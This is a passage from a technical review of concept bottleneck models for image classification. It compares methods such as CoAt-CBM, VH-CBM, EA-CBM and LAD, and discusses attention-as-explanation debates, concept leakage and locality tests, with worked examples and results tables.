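When the amounts are fixed for both patches and concepts, a patch of sky has to send its share to some concept, and the beak concept has to receive a share even if the image shows no beak. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow*, relax both requirements, so a patch can keep part of its amount at a small penalty. Their model, OTF-CBM, also learns how to score each match from images with hand-marked parts, instead of using cosine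 similarity. It reached 89.9 per cent on CUB, and 82.0 per cent after the researchers replaced the backgrounds with coloured noise. DOT-CBM fell from 85.3 to 67.5 per cent in the same test.

These gains depend on human part annotations, which language-named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues compare OTF-CBM only with other concept bottlenecks. In the ComFe experiments, an ordinary linear head on the small version of DINOv2 reached 88.1 per cent on CUB, while OTF-CBM uses the large version.

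### CoAt-CBM: one query for each phrase

CoAt-CBM replaces DOT-CBM's transport with cross-attention. In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) criticise DOT-CBM for relying on the CLS token to locate the object, which may fail on images unlike those used in pretraining. They also consider transport computationally demanding, although the transport and the adjusted amounts account for only about 2 per cent of the model's computation, according to the DOT-CBM supplement.

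To build the list of concepts, the researchers collected descriptions of each class from websites and reference sources. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, then used them to describe what the class looks like. The model classifies an image in five steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder produces the patch tokens and one global vector for the whole image. Learned projections turn each of these into a key and a value.
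2. Each concept i has its own learned query qᵢ. The model compares the query with every key, and a softmax over the patches and the global vector gives the attention weights αᵢⱼ.
3. The weighted values add up to one visual vector for the concept, eᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.
4. The concept's score sᵢ is the cosine similarity between eᵢ and tᵢ, CLIP's text vector for the phrase.
5. A linear layer computes the class scores from the concept scores alone.

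INTR and Prompt-CAM also use learned queries, but theirs stand for classes and have no text. In CoAt-CBM, the text vector gives each query a fixed target. If the query for "black wing" gathers features from the wing, the result should be close to CLIP's vector for those words.

Because CoAt-CBM scores concepts by similarity, it can also show that a concept is absent. Total attention cannot show this, since a softmax over patches always sums to one. When an image has no beak, the features gathered for that concept may still have a low similarity to the word "beak".

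However, the attention map is harder to use as an explanation because a query can put most of its weight on the global vector, which has no location. Like other attention maps, it also does not show which features at a location mattered.

### The contrastive loss, with numbers

Training combines the usual classification loss with a concept loss. For each image, the model divides all concepts into positives, which belong to the image's class, and negatives, which do not. The concept loss is

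L = −log [ P / (P + N) ]

where P is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the positive concepts, N is the same sum over the negative ones, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in score count. The loss is small when the positives dominate the total.

Suppose an image has two positive concepts with scores of 0.30 and 0.25, two negative ones with scores of 0.10 and 0.05, and a temperature of 0.1. The last column of the table shows the negative of the loss's derivative with respect to each score, which is how strongly the loss pushes that score up or down.

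| Concept | Score s | exp(s/τ) | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 0.30 | 20.09 | +0.74 |
| Positive 2 | 0.25 | 12.18 | +0.45 |
| Negative 1 | 0.10 | 2.72 | −0.74 |
| Negative 2 | 0.05 | 1.65 | −0.45 |

P is 32.27 and N is 4.37, so the loss is −log(32.27 / 36.64) ≈ 0.127. For a positive concept i, the push is

(1/τ) × exp(sᵢ/τ)/P × N/(P + N)

Only the middle factor differs between positive concepts, and it is largest for the concept with the highest score, so the loss pushes that score up the most. If positive 1 had a score of 0.50 and positive 2 only 0.05, the loss would drop to 0.029, even though positive 2 would score no higher than the weaker negative. One high-scoring concept per class can therefore be enough to make the loss low.

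Binary cross-entropy, the more common choice, treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question and pushes a positive concept's score up harder the lower it is. Zhong and colleagues argue that this ignores how concepts exclude one another. In their experiments, the contrastive loss did better on both accuracy and the relevance of the top concepts, even though its formula favours some concepts over others.

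A more serious concern is that the class label determines which concepts are positive. If "black wing" is on the list for crows, it counts as positive for every photograph of a crow, as it does with CUB's species-level labels. DOT-CBM has the same flaw, because its labels come from asking a language model whether a class usually has an attribute.

If no phrase belongs to more than one class, the concept loss is a second classification loss. P / (P + N) is then the softmax probability of the correct class, where each class's score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(s/τ) over its concepts. The model can minimise this loss by recognising the crow and raising the scores of all the phrases on its list. Only the fixed text vectors connect the scores to what the phrases mean.

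### Accuracy against ordinary classifiers

The table compares CoAt-CBM with other concept bottlenecks and with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen global vector. All the models use the same version of CLIP.

| Accuracy in per cent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Mean over all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.93 | 87.26 | 85.48 | 86.80 |
| Linear probe, fine-tuned encoder | – | – | – | 87.14 |
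| LaBo | 97.70 | 86.05 | 81.96 | – |
| DOT-CBM | 97.75 | 84.75 | 83.76 | – |
| CoAt-CBM | 98.51 | 89.19 | 89.13 | 90.00 |

CoAt-CBM beats the linear probe by 3.7 points on CUB, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on average, whereas LaBo and DOT-CBM score below the probe on all three datasets shown. Evidently, a model can use a bottleneck of phrases without losing accuracy.

The phrases probably do not explain the gain. The linear probe uses only the global vector, while CoAt-CBM also has the patch tokens and a trained query for every concept. Replacing the attention module with either of two common methods for adapting a pretrained network lowered accuracy on CUB to 86.0 and 85.8 per cent, close to the linear probe. Attention over patches can help without any concepts, as it did for the plain attention head in the *DDxBasis* experiments. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary classifier with the same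 queries and no text.

The text may contribute more when there is little training data. With one training image per class, CoAt-CBM averaged 56.5 per cent and the linear probe 51.5, a gap of 5 points. The gap was 3.8 points with eight images per class and 3.2 with the full training sets. This is consistent with the lists supplying knowledge about each class that a few photographs cannot.

### Relevance judged by GPT models

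Zhong and colleagues use language models to judge the explanations too. For each test image they take as many top-scoring concepts as the image's class has on its list, and then compute two percentages:

- **Concept discrimination relevance** is the share of these concepts that GPT-4o, which can process images, considers relevant to the photograph.
- **Causal consistency** is the share that GPT-3.5-Turbo considers relevant to the class the model predicted.

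If a class has eight concepts and GPT-4o accepts six of the top eight, the image's relevance is 75 per cent. CoAt-CBM averaged 89.6 per cent for relevance and 94.8 per cent for consistency on CIFAR-10. On CUB, it averaged 72.5 per cent for relevance and 88.7 per cent for consistency, while LaBo scored 58.8 and 72.8 per cent.

Causal consistency and relevance both measure plausibility. Despite its name, causal consistency involves no intervention, and GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the concepts and judges their consistency. A black-box classifier that predicted a species and then printed the phrases listed for it would have almost perfect consistency. Its relevance would also be high whenever the prediction was right and the bird looked typical, even though it had not detected any features. The concept loss trains CoAt-CBM to give much the same output as this classifier.

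The results leave this possibility open. On all six datasets, the top concepts fitted the predicted class more often than the photograph, as they would if the model relied on the list. But a different language model judged each kind of fit, and GPT-4o, which judged the fit to the photograph, may just be stricter.

Some phrases are also too vague to test. For a photograph of beef tartare, one of CoAt-CBM's top three concepts was "warm and appetizing visual impression", which the paper marks as correct. CoAt-CBM's top concepts for a photograph of an Acadian Flycatcher were more specific and included whitish underparts and olive-green upperparts. CLIP's own top concept for the same bird photograph was a green breast band found only in females.

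### Same accuracy, different concepts

The most informative experiment removes the concept loss. In the table, "relevant" is the share of top concepts that GPT-4o accepted for the photograph.

| Per cent | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 relevant | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 relevant | CUB accuracy | CUB relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.15 | 37.98 | 77.22 | 34.77 | 62.21 | 36.10 |
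| CoAt-CBM without concept loss | 98.43 | 9.88 | 89.09 | 15.02 | 88.47 | 37.61 |
| CoAt-CBM with binary cross-entropy | 98.21 | 82.16 | 88.24 | 60.48 | 86.80 | 65.29 |
| CoAt-CBM | 98.51 | 89.64 | 89.19 | 68.55 | 89.13 | 72.49 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the loss barely changes accuracy, from 98.51 to 98.43 per cent, but reduces the share of top concepts relevant to the photograph from 89.64 to 9.88 per cent. Without the loss, the top concepts are also much less relevant than CLIP's own, so training on the class labels alone made the names worse than they were at the start.

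This happens even though every score is a similarity to the phrase's text vector. The learned queries and projections can produce any pattern of similarities that separates the ten classes, and the linear layer can use a pattern in which "feathers" scores highest for trucks. Text vectors alone therefore do not ensure that a concept's scores match its name. BotCL and the Concept Transformer had already shown that accuracy is a poor measure of concept quality, but the contrast between the two is unusually sharp here.

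With the loss, the names fit again, but this is due to the class labels. The experiment cannot show whether "black wing" responds to wings or to crows, because in a typical photograph either response would satisfy both the loss and GPT-4o.

Zhong and colleagues also let groups of concepts share a query. With one query for every ten concepts, accuracy on CUB fell from 89.1 to 86.3 per cent, still above the linear probe. With one for every hundred, it fell to 73.5 per cent, while accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, fell by little more than a point. They take this as evidence that separate queries help to disentangle the concepts. But more queries also give the classifier more summaries of the image, which could raise accuracy regardless of what the concepts mean. Sharing has a clearer drawback for explanations, because concepts with the same query have the same attention map.

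### Refining the concepts with a few annotations

A few human labels may help if neither text vectors nor class labels can guarantee a concept's meaning. In 2024, Selvaraj and colleagues added a trainable layer to CLIP's scores and labelled the concepts in a few images per class. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.4 to 63.5 per cent, and class accuracy rose from 75.8 to 81.5 per cent.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels more sparingly. Its model, VH-CBM, is based on the idea that CLIP's score for a single phrase may be wrong even when its image vectors place similar images close together. If people label the concepts in some images, the model can apply those labels to similar images.

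VH-CBM does this with a Gaussian process for each concept, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new image from the labelled images around it. The influence of a labelled image a on a new image b depends on the distance between their vectors:

K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

Here α and ρ are learned constants. At a distance of ρ, the exponential factor is 0.61, and at 3ρ it is 0.01, so distant images have little influence. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high where few labelled images are nearby. VH-CBM uses this estimate to choose which concepts people should label next. A linear layer then predicts the class from the concept values.

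The researchers started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340, or 7 per cent of the CUB training set. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false detections. The calibration error measures the gap between the model's confidence in a concept and how often the model is right.

| CUB | Concept F1 | Species F1 | Calibration error |
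|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Standard bottleneck, 7% of labels | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Standard bottleneck, all labels | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| VH-CBM with DINO | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

With CLIP, VH-CBM's concepts are much better than those of LaBo and the label-free model, and slightly better than VLG-CBM's. Its calibration error is close to zero, so a user can tell which concept values to doubt. VH-CBM with CLIP also did better on a skin lesion dataset, with a concept F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.42 for the three models without human labels.

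The best bird results come from DINO, which has no text encoder, so in that version the concept names get their meaning entirely from people's labels. Results on CUB may also overstate how well the method works. If the dataset's 112 attributes have the species-level labels from Koh and colleagues' vote, a new image needs only a labelled neighbour of the same or a similar species. VH-CBM could then predict "black wing" correctly without any information about the wing.

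Labels that mark where a concept appears address this more directly. Yan and colleagues train a CLIP-based model, EA-CBM, in which each concept's score is the average of its map over the image patches. The training losses favour evidence inside the marked region. They also require that blurring this region lower the score more than blurring another part of the same object does. After training, the model needs only the image.

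On CUB, EA-CBM's strongest evidence was near the right body part in 98.4 per cent of cases, by the same lenient test that the label-free models mostly failed. Without the region losses, the figure was 17.8 per cent, though species accuracy was almost unchanged at about 86 per cent. With concept labels and marked regions on only 5 per cent of the training images, EA-CBM still beat the best competing model, which was trained on all the concept labels, by 29.3 points.

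Locating concepts correctly did little to improve EA-CBM's predictions of them. Its mean average precision for CUB concepts was 32.1 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for the best competitor. CUB's noisy attribute labels probably lower this figure for every model.

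## Tests of whether the named concepts drive the prediction, 2019 to 2026

An explanation such as "crow, because of the black wing" can be wrong in two ways. The classifier may not have used the "black wing" score as the explanation suggests, or the score may have responded to something other than a black wing. A 2019 dispute about text classifiers concerned the first problem, while later tests of concept bottlenecks mostly concern the second.

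### The dispute over attention weights

The text classifiers in the dispute used a recurrent network, which processes a text in order and gives each word a vector that can depend on all the other words. An attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and researchers often presented the weights as an explanation of the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

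For the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with a recurrent network and about 0.65 with a network that processes each word separately.

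For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights, which often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was the same. They concluded that attention weights should not be treated as explanations. They found exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and changing the weights did change the prediction.

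Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a lower standard, asking only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged for at least 84 per cent of documents on each of four datasets. When they removed items one by one until the decision changed, ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In models that did not combine information across words before the attention layer, attention generally did at least as well as gradients.

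Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly, one text at a time, so the network might never produce such weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second network to copy the first one's outputs while attending to different words. This worked on film reviews, where the second network's attention was very different but its F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original.

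They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word on its own. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original attention had evidently learned something about which words matter, even though the first network could have made its predictions without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on two news datasets, so attention can explain little there.

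*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises this reply. A second network that has to copy the first one's mistakes will tend to rely on the same patterns in the data, which makes very different attention harder to find. That difficulty is therefore weak evidence that the original weights are the right explanation.

The studies agree more on the source of the problem, which is that mixing information between words before the attention step weakens the link between an attention weight and the word it appears to highlight. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that in every model tested, attention corresponded more closely to the importance of the vectors it averages than to the importance of the input words.

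### What an additive concept head answers

Some of these studies' objections also apply to concept-based attention, although none of the studies tested concepts or images. One objection is that a large attention weight may have little effect on the prediction. In the Concept Transformer, this effect can be calculated exactly. The score for class i is a sum of products γₖβₖᵢ, where γₖ is the relevance score of concept k and βₖᵢ is its weight for class i. The gradient of the score with respect to γₖ is βₖᵢ, so multiplying attention by gradient gives the concept's contribution. Serrano and Smith ranked attention weights in text models by the same product, which is only an approximation there, and this ranking often required removing the fewest weights to change the model's decision.

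Eggen and colleagues likewise combine attention with gradients instead of using the weights alone. They note that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, which are a standard way to divide credit among the inputs to a prediction. In an additive head, the products γₖβₖᵢ are Shapley values if deleting one concept does not redistribute its attention to the others.

Whether different relevance scores could give the same prediction depends partly on the number of classes. With n classes, fixing all the probabilities gives n − 1 equations for the relevance scores, and requiring the scores to sum to one gives another. The even-or-odd digit task has ten concepts and two classes, so there are two equations for ten unknowns, and many sets of scores give the same prediction. With 108 concepts, 200 bird species and one attention head, there are more equations than unknowns, so usually only one set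 fits exactly. Even then, quite different scores could give nearly the same probabilities when the model is very confident.

The objection about mixing remains unanswered because patch tokens draw on the whole image, and Proposition 1 covers only the step after that. INTR, Prompt-CAM and the audio-visual version of AGCM are more open to objection because their class scores are also not sums over attended units.

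The video model MoTIF provides the most direct evidence on the last step, from concepts to prediction, because its predictions depended far more on its top-ranked concepts than on random ones. This result does not show what the concept scores themselves respond to.

### How a concept score can reveal the class

Leakage can occur even when a model predicts every concept correctly. Suppose a model has one concept, "black wing", and must identify four species.

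| Species | Black wing? | Model's score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | 0.95 | 1 |
| Blackbird | Yes | 0.85 | 1 |
| Canary | No | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cardinal | No | 0.05 | 0 |

Every concept score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100 per cent. But the scores also differ between species that share the same answer, and a linear classifier can use these differences. It can give species i the class score 2sᵢs − sᵢ², where s is the concept score for the photograph and sᵢ is the usual concept score for that species. The species whose sᵢ is closest to s gets the highest class score, so the model identifies all four birds. With rounded concept scores, it could only separate the first two from the last two.

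Leakage also explains how correcting a concept score can make a prediction wrong. If a person corrects the blackbird's score from 0.85 to the true value of 1, the classifier changes its answer to "crow". This may be why supplying the true concepts made one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models slightly worse.

Attention weights can leak a lot of information because they can take any value between 0 and 1. The Concept Transformer does not prevent small differences in relevance from encoding the species. BotCL pushes its concept activations towards 0 or 1, but a stronger push lowered its accuracy. The leakage loss in f-CBM addresses the problem most directly, although it can miss information that only a combination of scores carries.

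### Random strings as concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bottleneck can perform well even with meaningless or irrelevant concepts. They replaced the concept list with 2,500 random strings of letters in one test and with words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law in another. The models still classified more than 85 per cent of photographs correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

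Many recent bottlenecks have a design weakness. One linear layer computes the concept scores W_c f from the image features f, and a second computes the class scores W_f W_c f. Because the two matrices multiply into one, the model is an ordinary linear classifier in two steps.

Suppose an image has two features with values 2 and 1. The first concept score is their sum, 3, and the second is their difference, 1. If the best class score is four times the first feature, the classifier can compute it by doubling both concept scores and adding them, which gives 8. This recovers the first feature from the concept scores, and the calculation is the same whether the concepts are called "black wing" and "yellow beak" or "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud".

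Tapli and colleagues propose three remedies. The first replaces the linear concept layer with a small network containing a non-linear step, so the matrices no longer merge. With random strings, accuracy on the 100-class task then fell by about 25 points. They conclude that the non-linear step forces predictions to depend on the concepts.

The results support a weaker conclusion, that the non-linear step makes accuracy sensitive to the choice of concepts but does not remove leakage. This model reached 85.5 per cent accuracy with relevant concepts and still reached about 60 per cent with random strings, where guessing would give 1 per cent. An image-and-text network gives every string some similarity to every image, and these similarities vary with the content of the image, so a classifier can use them even if the strings mean nothing.

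The second remedy checks a concept list before training. For each image, it applies a softmax to the 100 highest standardised concept similarities and computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out, and its maximum is log 100 ≈ 4.61.

| Average entropy | ImageNet, 100 classes | Places365 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 3.08 | 4.31 |
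| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant lists for objects and scenes. For birds, human-annotated attributes score only slightly better than a list about Roman law. The network used to compute the similarities may capture small details poorly, as CLIP does, or too many attributes may apply to each bird for a few to stand out. High entropy therefore does not show that a list is bad. Tapli and colleagues also warn that no single threshold suits every image-and-text network.

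The third remedy tries to recover accuracy by training the final classifier to imitate an ordinary linear classifier that has access to all the image features. This raised accuracy on the 100-class task from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent, compared with 91.3 for the ordinary classifier. On Places365 it rose from 33.6 to 35.4 per cent, compared with 47.3. The imitation could teach the classifier to make better use of leaked information, and Tapli and colleagues write that such models need further tests for leakage.

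They did not test any of the attention designs. Their algebra applies to the medical model of Hu and colleagues, whose concept scores and classifier are both linear, but not directly to the Concept Transformer or CoAt-CBM, because a softmax separates the matrices. However, a softmax alone does not tie the scores to their named concepts. Without its concept loss, CoAt-CBM stayed accurate, but most of its top concepts did not fit the photograph. In these models, the labels and losses used in training have to link each score to its name.

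### What each kind of test can show

Researchers have used several kinds of test to check that link, and a model can pass each of them for the wrong reason.

| Test | What a good result shows | How a misleading model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotations | Scores or maps match what people marked | It recognises the species and reproduces its usual attributes |
| Deleting or inserting concepts | The classifier uses the highly ranked scores | The scores respond to the background |
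| Intervention | True concept values improve the prediction | The corrected values reveal the class |
| Judgments by people | The explanation looks right or helps people predict the model's answers | The explanation is convincing but unrelated to the computation |
| Judgments by language models | The concepts fit the image or class, according to another model | It lists typical phrases for the class it predicts |
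| Altering the image | The score depends on the altered region | It responds to the wrong property of that region |

The results of deletion tests also depend on what replaces the deleted concept. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because the attention layer would otherwise produce an unusually small vector, unlike any the classifier had received in training. But rescaling also increases the influence of everything that remains, so the test no longer measures the effect of the deletion alone.

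Interventions have a different limit, because changing a score by hand bypasses the part of the model that computes it from the image. Yan and colleagues point out that the correction does not change the evidence the concept predictor relies on. If the predictor mistakes a dark background for a black wing, correcting the score for one photograph will fix that prediction, but the predictor can make the same mistake on the next photograph with a dark background.

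BotCL's user study tested plausibility, while AtomEx's came closer to testing whether people understand the model. Judgments by language models, such as CoAt-CBM's, are cheaper to collect than human ones but have so far measured only plausibility.

Of these tests, only altering the image checks the step from the picture to the concept score by changing what the model receives.

### Covering the named part or another one

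A concept has locality if its score depends on the part it names and stays the same when other parts change. Yan and colleagues tested this in EA-CBM, the model trained on marked concept regions. They covered the named part with the average colour of the rest of the image, then covered areas of about the same size elsewhere on the same object. The second step served as a control, because covering any part of an image can change a network's output.

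The table shows how often covering the named part lowered the score more than covering other areas did. If it made no difference which area was covered, the figure would be close to 50 per cent.

| Per cent of cases | Everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | Birds (CUB) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 51.3 | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| ProtoCBM | 52.8 | 60.2 | 70.5 |
| PGCM | 64.6 | 83.7 | 92.1 |
| EA-CBM without region losses | 57.1 | 66.3 | 76.1 |
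| EA-CBM | 78.2 | 96.1 | 100.0 |

CEM gives each concept one vector for its presence and another for its absence, much as AGCM does. ProtoCBM compares image regions with prototypes, and PGCM first divides the image into parts. CEM predicted the concepts of everyday objects well, with a mean average precision of 86.8 per cent, but its scores depended hardly more on the named part than on the rest of the object. It may have recognised the object and inferred its parts, which could also explain how the Concept Transformer detected wheels and torsos.

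EA-CBM uses three losses to improve locality:

1. **Matching** averages the patch tokens in a marked region and trains the result to resemble the filter for that concept more than the filters for others.
2. **Grounding** rewards positive evidence inside the region and penalises it outside.
3. **Perturbation** blurs the named part and other parts in separate copies of the image, and trains the score to fall more for the named part.

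The main term of the perturbation loss is

log(1 + exp(0.25 − (Δ_other − Δ_named)))

where each Δ is the change in the concept score after blurring. If blurring the wing changes the "black wing" score by −0.8 and blurring the belly changes it by −0.1, the difference is 0.7 and the loss is 0.49. If both change it by −0.4, the loss is 0.83. Two further terms train the score to fall when the named part is blurred and to stay the same when other parts are.

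Yan and colleagues trained versions with different combinations of the losses. On birds, they affected the maps and the scores separately.

| Region losses used on CUB | Map peaks near the right part (per cent) | Covering the named part matters more (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3 |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6 |
| Perturbation | 23.5 | 95.2 |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1 |

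Matching and grounding moved almost every map to the right part of the bird but barely increased how much the scores depended on that part. The perturbation loss made the scores depend on the named part, although most maps still peaked elsewhere. Both results are possible because patch tokens share information, so a token on the branch can hold evidence about the wing.

The Concept Transformer and ASCENT-ViT use explanation losses, and AGCM uses a map loss, to train attention to fall on annotated locations and so make their explanations trustworthy. Evidence from CUB suggests that this training can produce a nearly perfect map without making the score depend on the pixels the map highlights, which is a serious problem for these designs. ASCENT-ViT may be especially prone to this because its tokens also sample features from elsewhere in the image.

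Yan and colleagues did not test any of these three models, so nobody knows how large the problem is for them. The pattern also varied between datasets. On faces, the named part mattered more in 76.1 per cent of cases, and matching and grounding alone raised this share to 90.8 per cent. Li and Mahmoud's experiments with partly hidden faces also suggest that AGCM's scores depend on the right regions, although the experiments covered only a few images.

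EA-CBM's success also needs qualification. Its training includes blurred parts, which resemble the covered parts in the test, although the test fills them in differently. Each combination of losses was trained only once. The test cannot show whether "black wing" responds to the wing's colour or just to the presence of a wing.

EA-CBM also has the linear structure that Tapli and colleagues criticise. Each concept score is a linear function of the average patch token, and the class scores are linear in the concept scores. The link between each concept score and its name therefore depends on the labels and region losses.

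### Deleting concepts from an existing network

The models above include concepts in their own computation. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) instead look for named concepts in an already trained network, without changing it. They call their method Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD).

For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To find where a phrase applies, LAD draws a small red circle at each point of a grid and uses CLIP to compare each marked image with the phrase. This gives a matrix S with one row per position and one column per phrase. LAD then looks for a matrix W that makes

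A ≈ SWᵀ

where A holds the network's own features at each position. Each column of W is the pattern of features that goes with one phrase. For a new image, LAD keeps W fixed and works out how much of each pattern is needed to rebuild the features.

Akash and colleagues feed the reconstructed features back into the network's classifier head, so they can insert or delete concepts and measure the effect. A high insertion score means that adding the top concepts quickly restores the prediction, and a high deletion score means that removing them quickly damages it. A high deletion score is therefore good here, unlike in the pixel-deletion tests of SCOUTER and BotCL.

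| Method, on 500 ImageNet classes | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE, without names | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Same features, with learned maps instead of phrases | 0.942 | 0.507 |

These results are for a ResNet, a convolutional network. LAD's concepts matter to the ResNet's predictions almost as much as those of FACE, the strongest of the methods that do not name their concepts. When Akash and colleagues replaced the phrase maps with maps learned from the features alone, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language helps find the directions the classifier uses. The comparison does not show that the names are correct, because it did not include unrelated phrases. Experiments by Tapli and colleagues suggest that such a control is necessary.

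On skin lesions, the deletion score was only 0.418. Many concept maps marked the lesion's edge or the surrounding skin, while doctors rely heavily on the patterns inside the lesion. Removing the concepts left most of the evidence in place, which Akash and colleagues report as a limitation.

LAD decomposed a vision transformer's patch tokens before the last layer, and the reconstruction kept 98 per cent of the network's predictions. The insertion score was also 0.98, but deleting the concepts barely changed the predictions, giving a deletion score of 0.02.

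The CLS token explains most of the contradiction. The network's head uses only this token, which has already collected information from the patches in earlier layers. LAD removes the patch concepts but leaves the CLS token unchanged, so the network can still recognise the image. This could also explain the high insertion score and the preserved predictions, since the CLS token may already contain the information needed for the prediction before any concept is restored. Akash and colleagues therefore write that the score of 0.02 is not comparable with the results for convolutional networks.

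The finding matters for concept-based attention when a model can use the CLS token instead of the patches. CoAt-CBM is vulnerable because its queries can attend to CLIP's global vector instead of the patches. The Concept Transformer's local module is less vulnerable because its relevance scores come from patch tokens alone. Deleting a concept score also differs from deleting a pattern in the patches. If the prediction uses only the concept scores, as in MoTIF, the CLS token cannot make up for a deleted score.

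The maps from the vision transformer were poor as well. For an elephant, the map for "large ears" covered the whole head, and for a crocodile, the map for "cold blooded" marked the surrounding rock and water. Maps for concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, were better. Akash and colleagues take this as evidence that methods designed for convolutional networks do not transfer directly to transformers, and they suggest using the CLS token's attention instead.

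When Yan and colleagues froze CLIP's vision transformer and trained only the concept filters and the classifier, 95.5 per cent of the maps on CUB peaked near the right part. Their method learned from marked regions, whereas LAD had only CLIP's estimate of where each phrase applied. CLIP's patch tokens evidently hold enough information to locate a bird's parts, but a method may need human annotations to find it.
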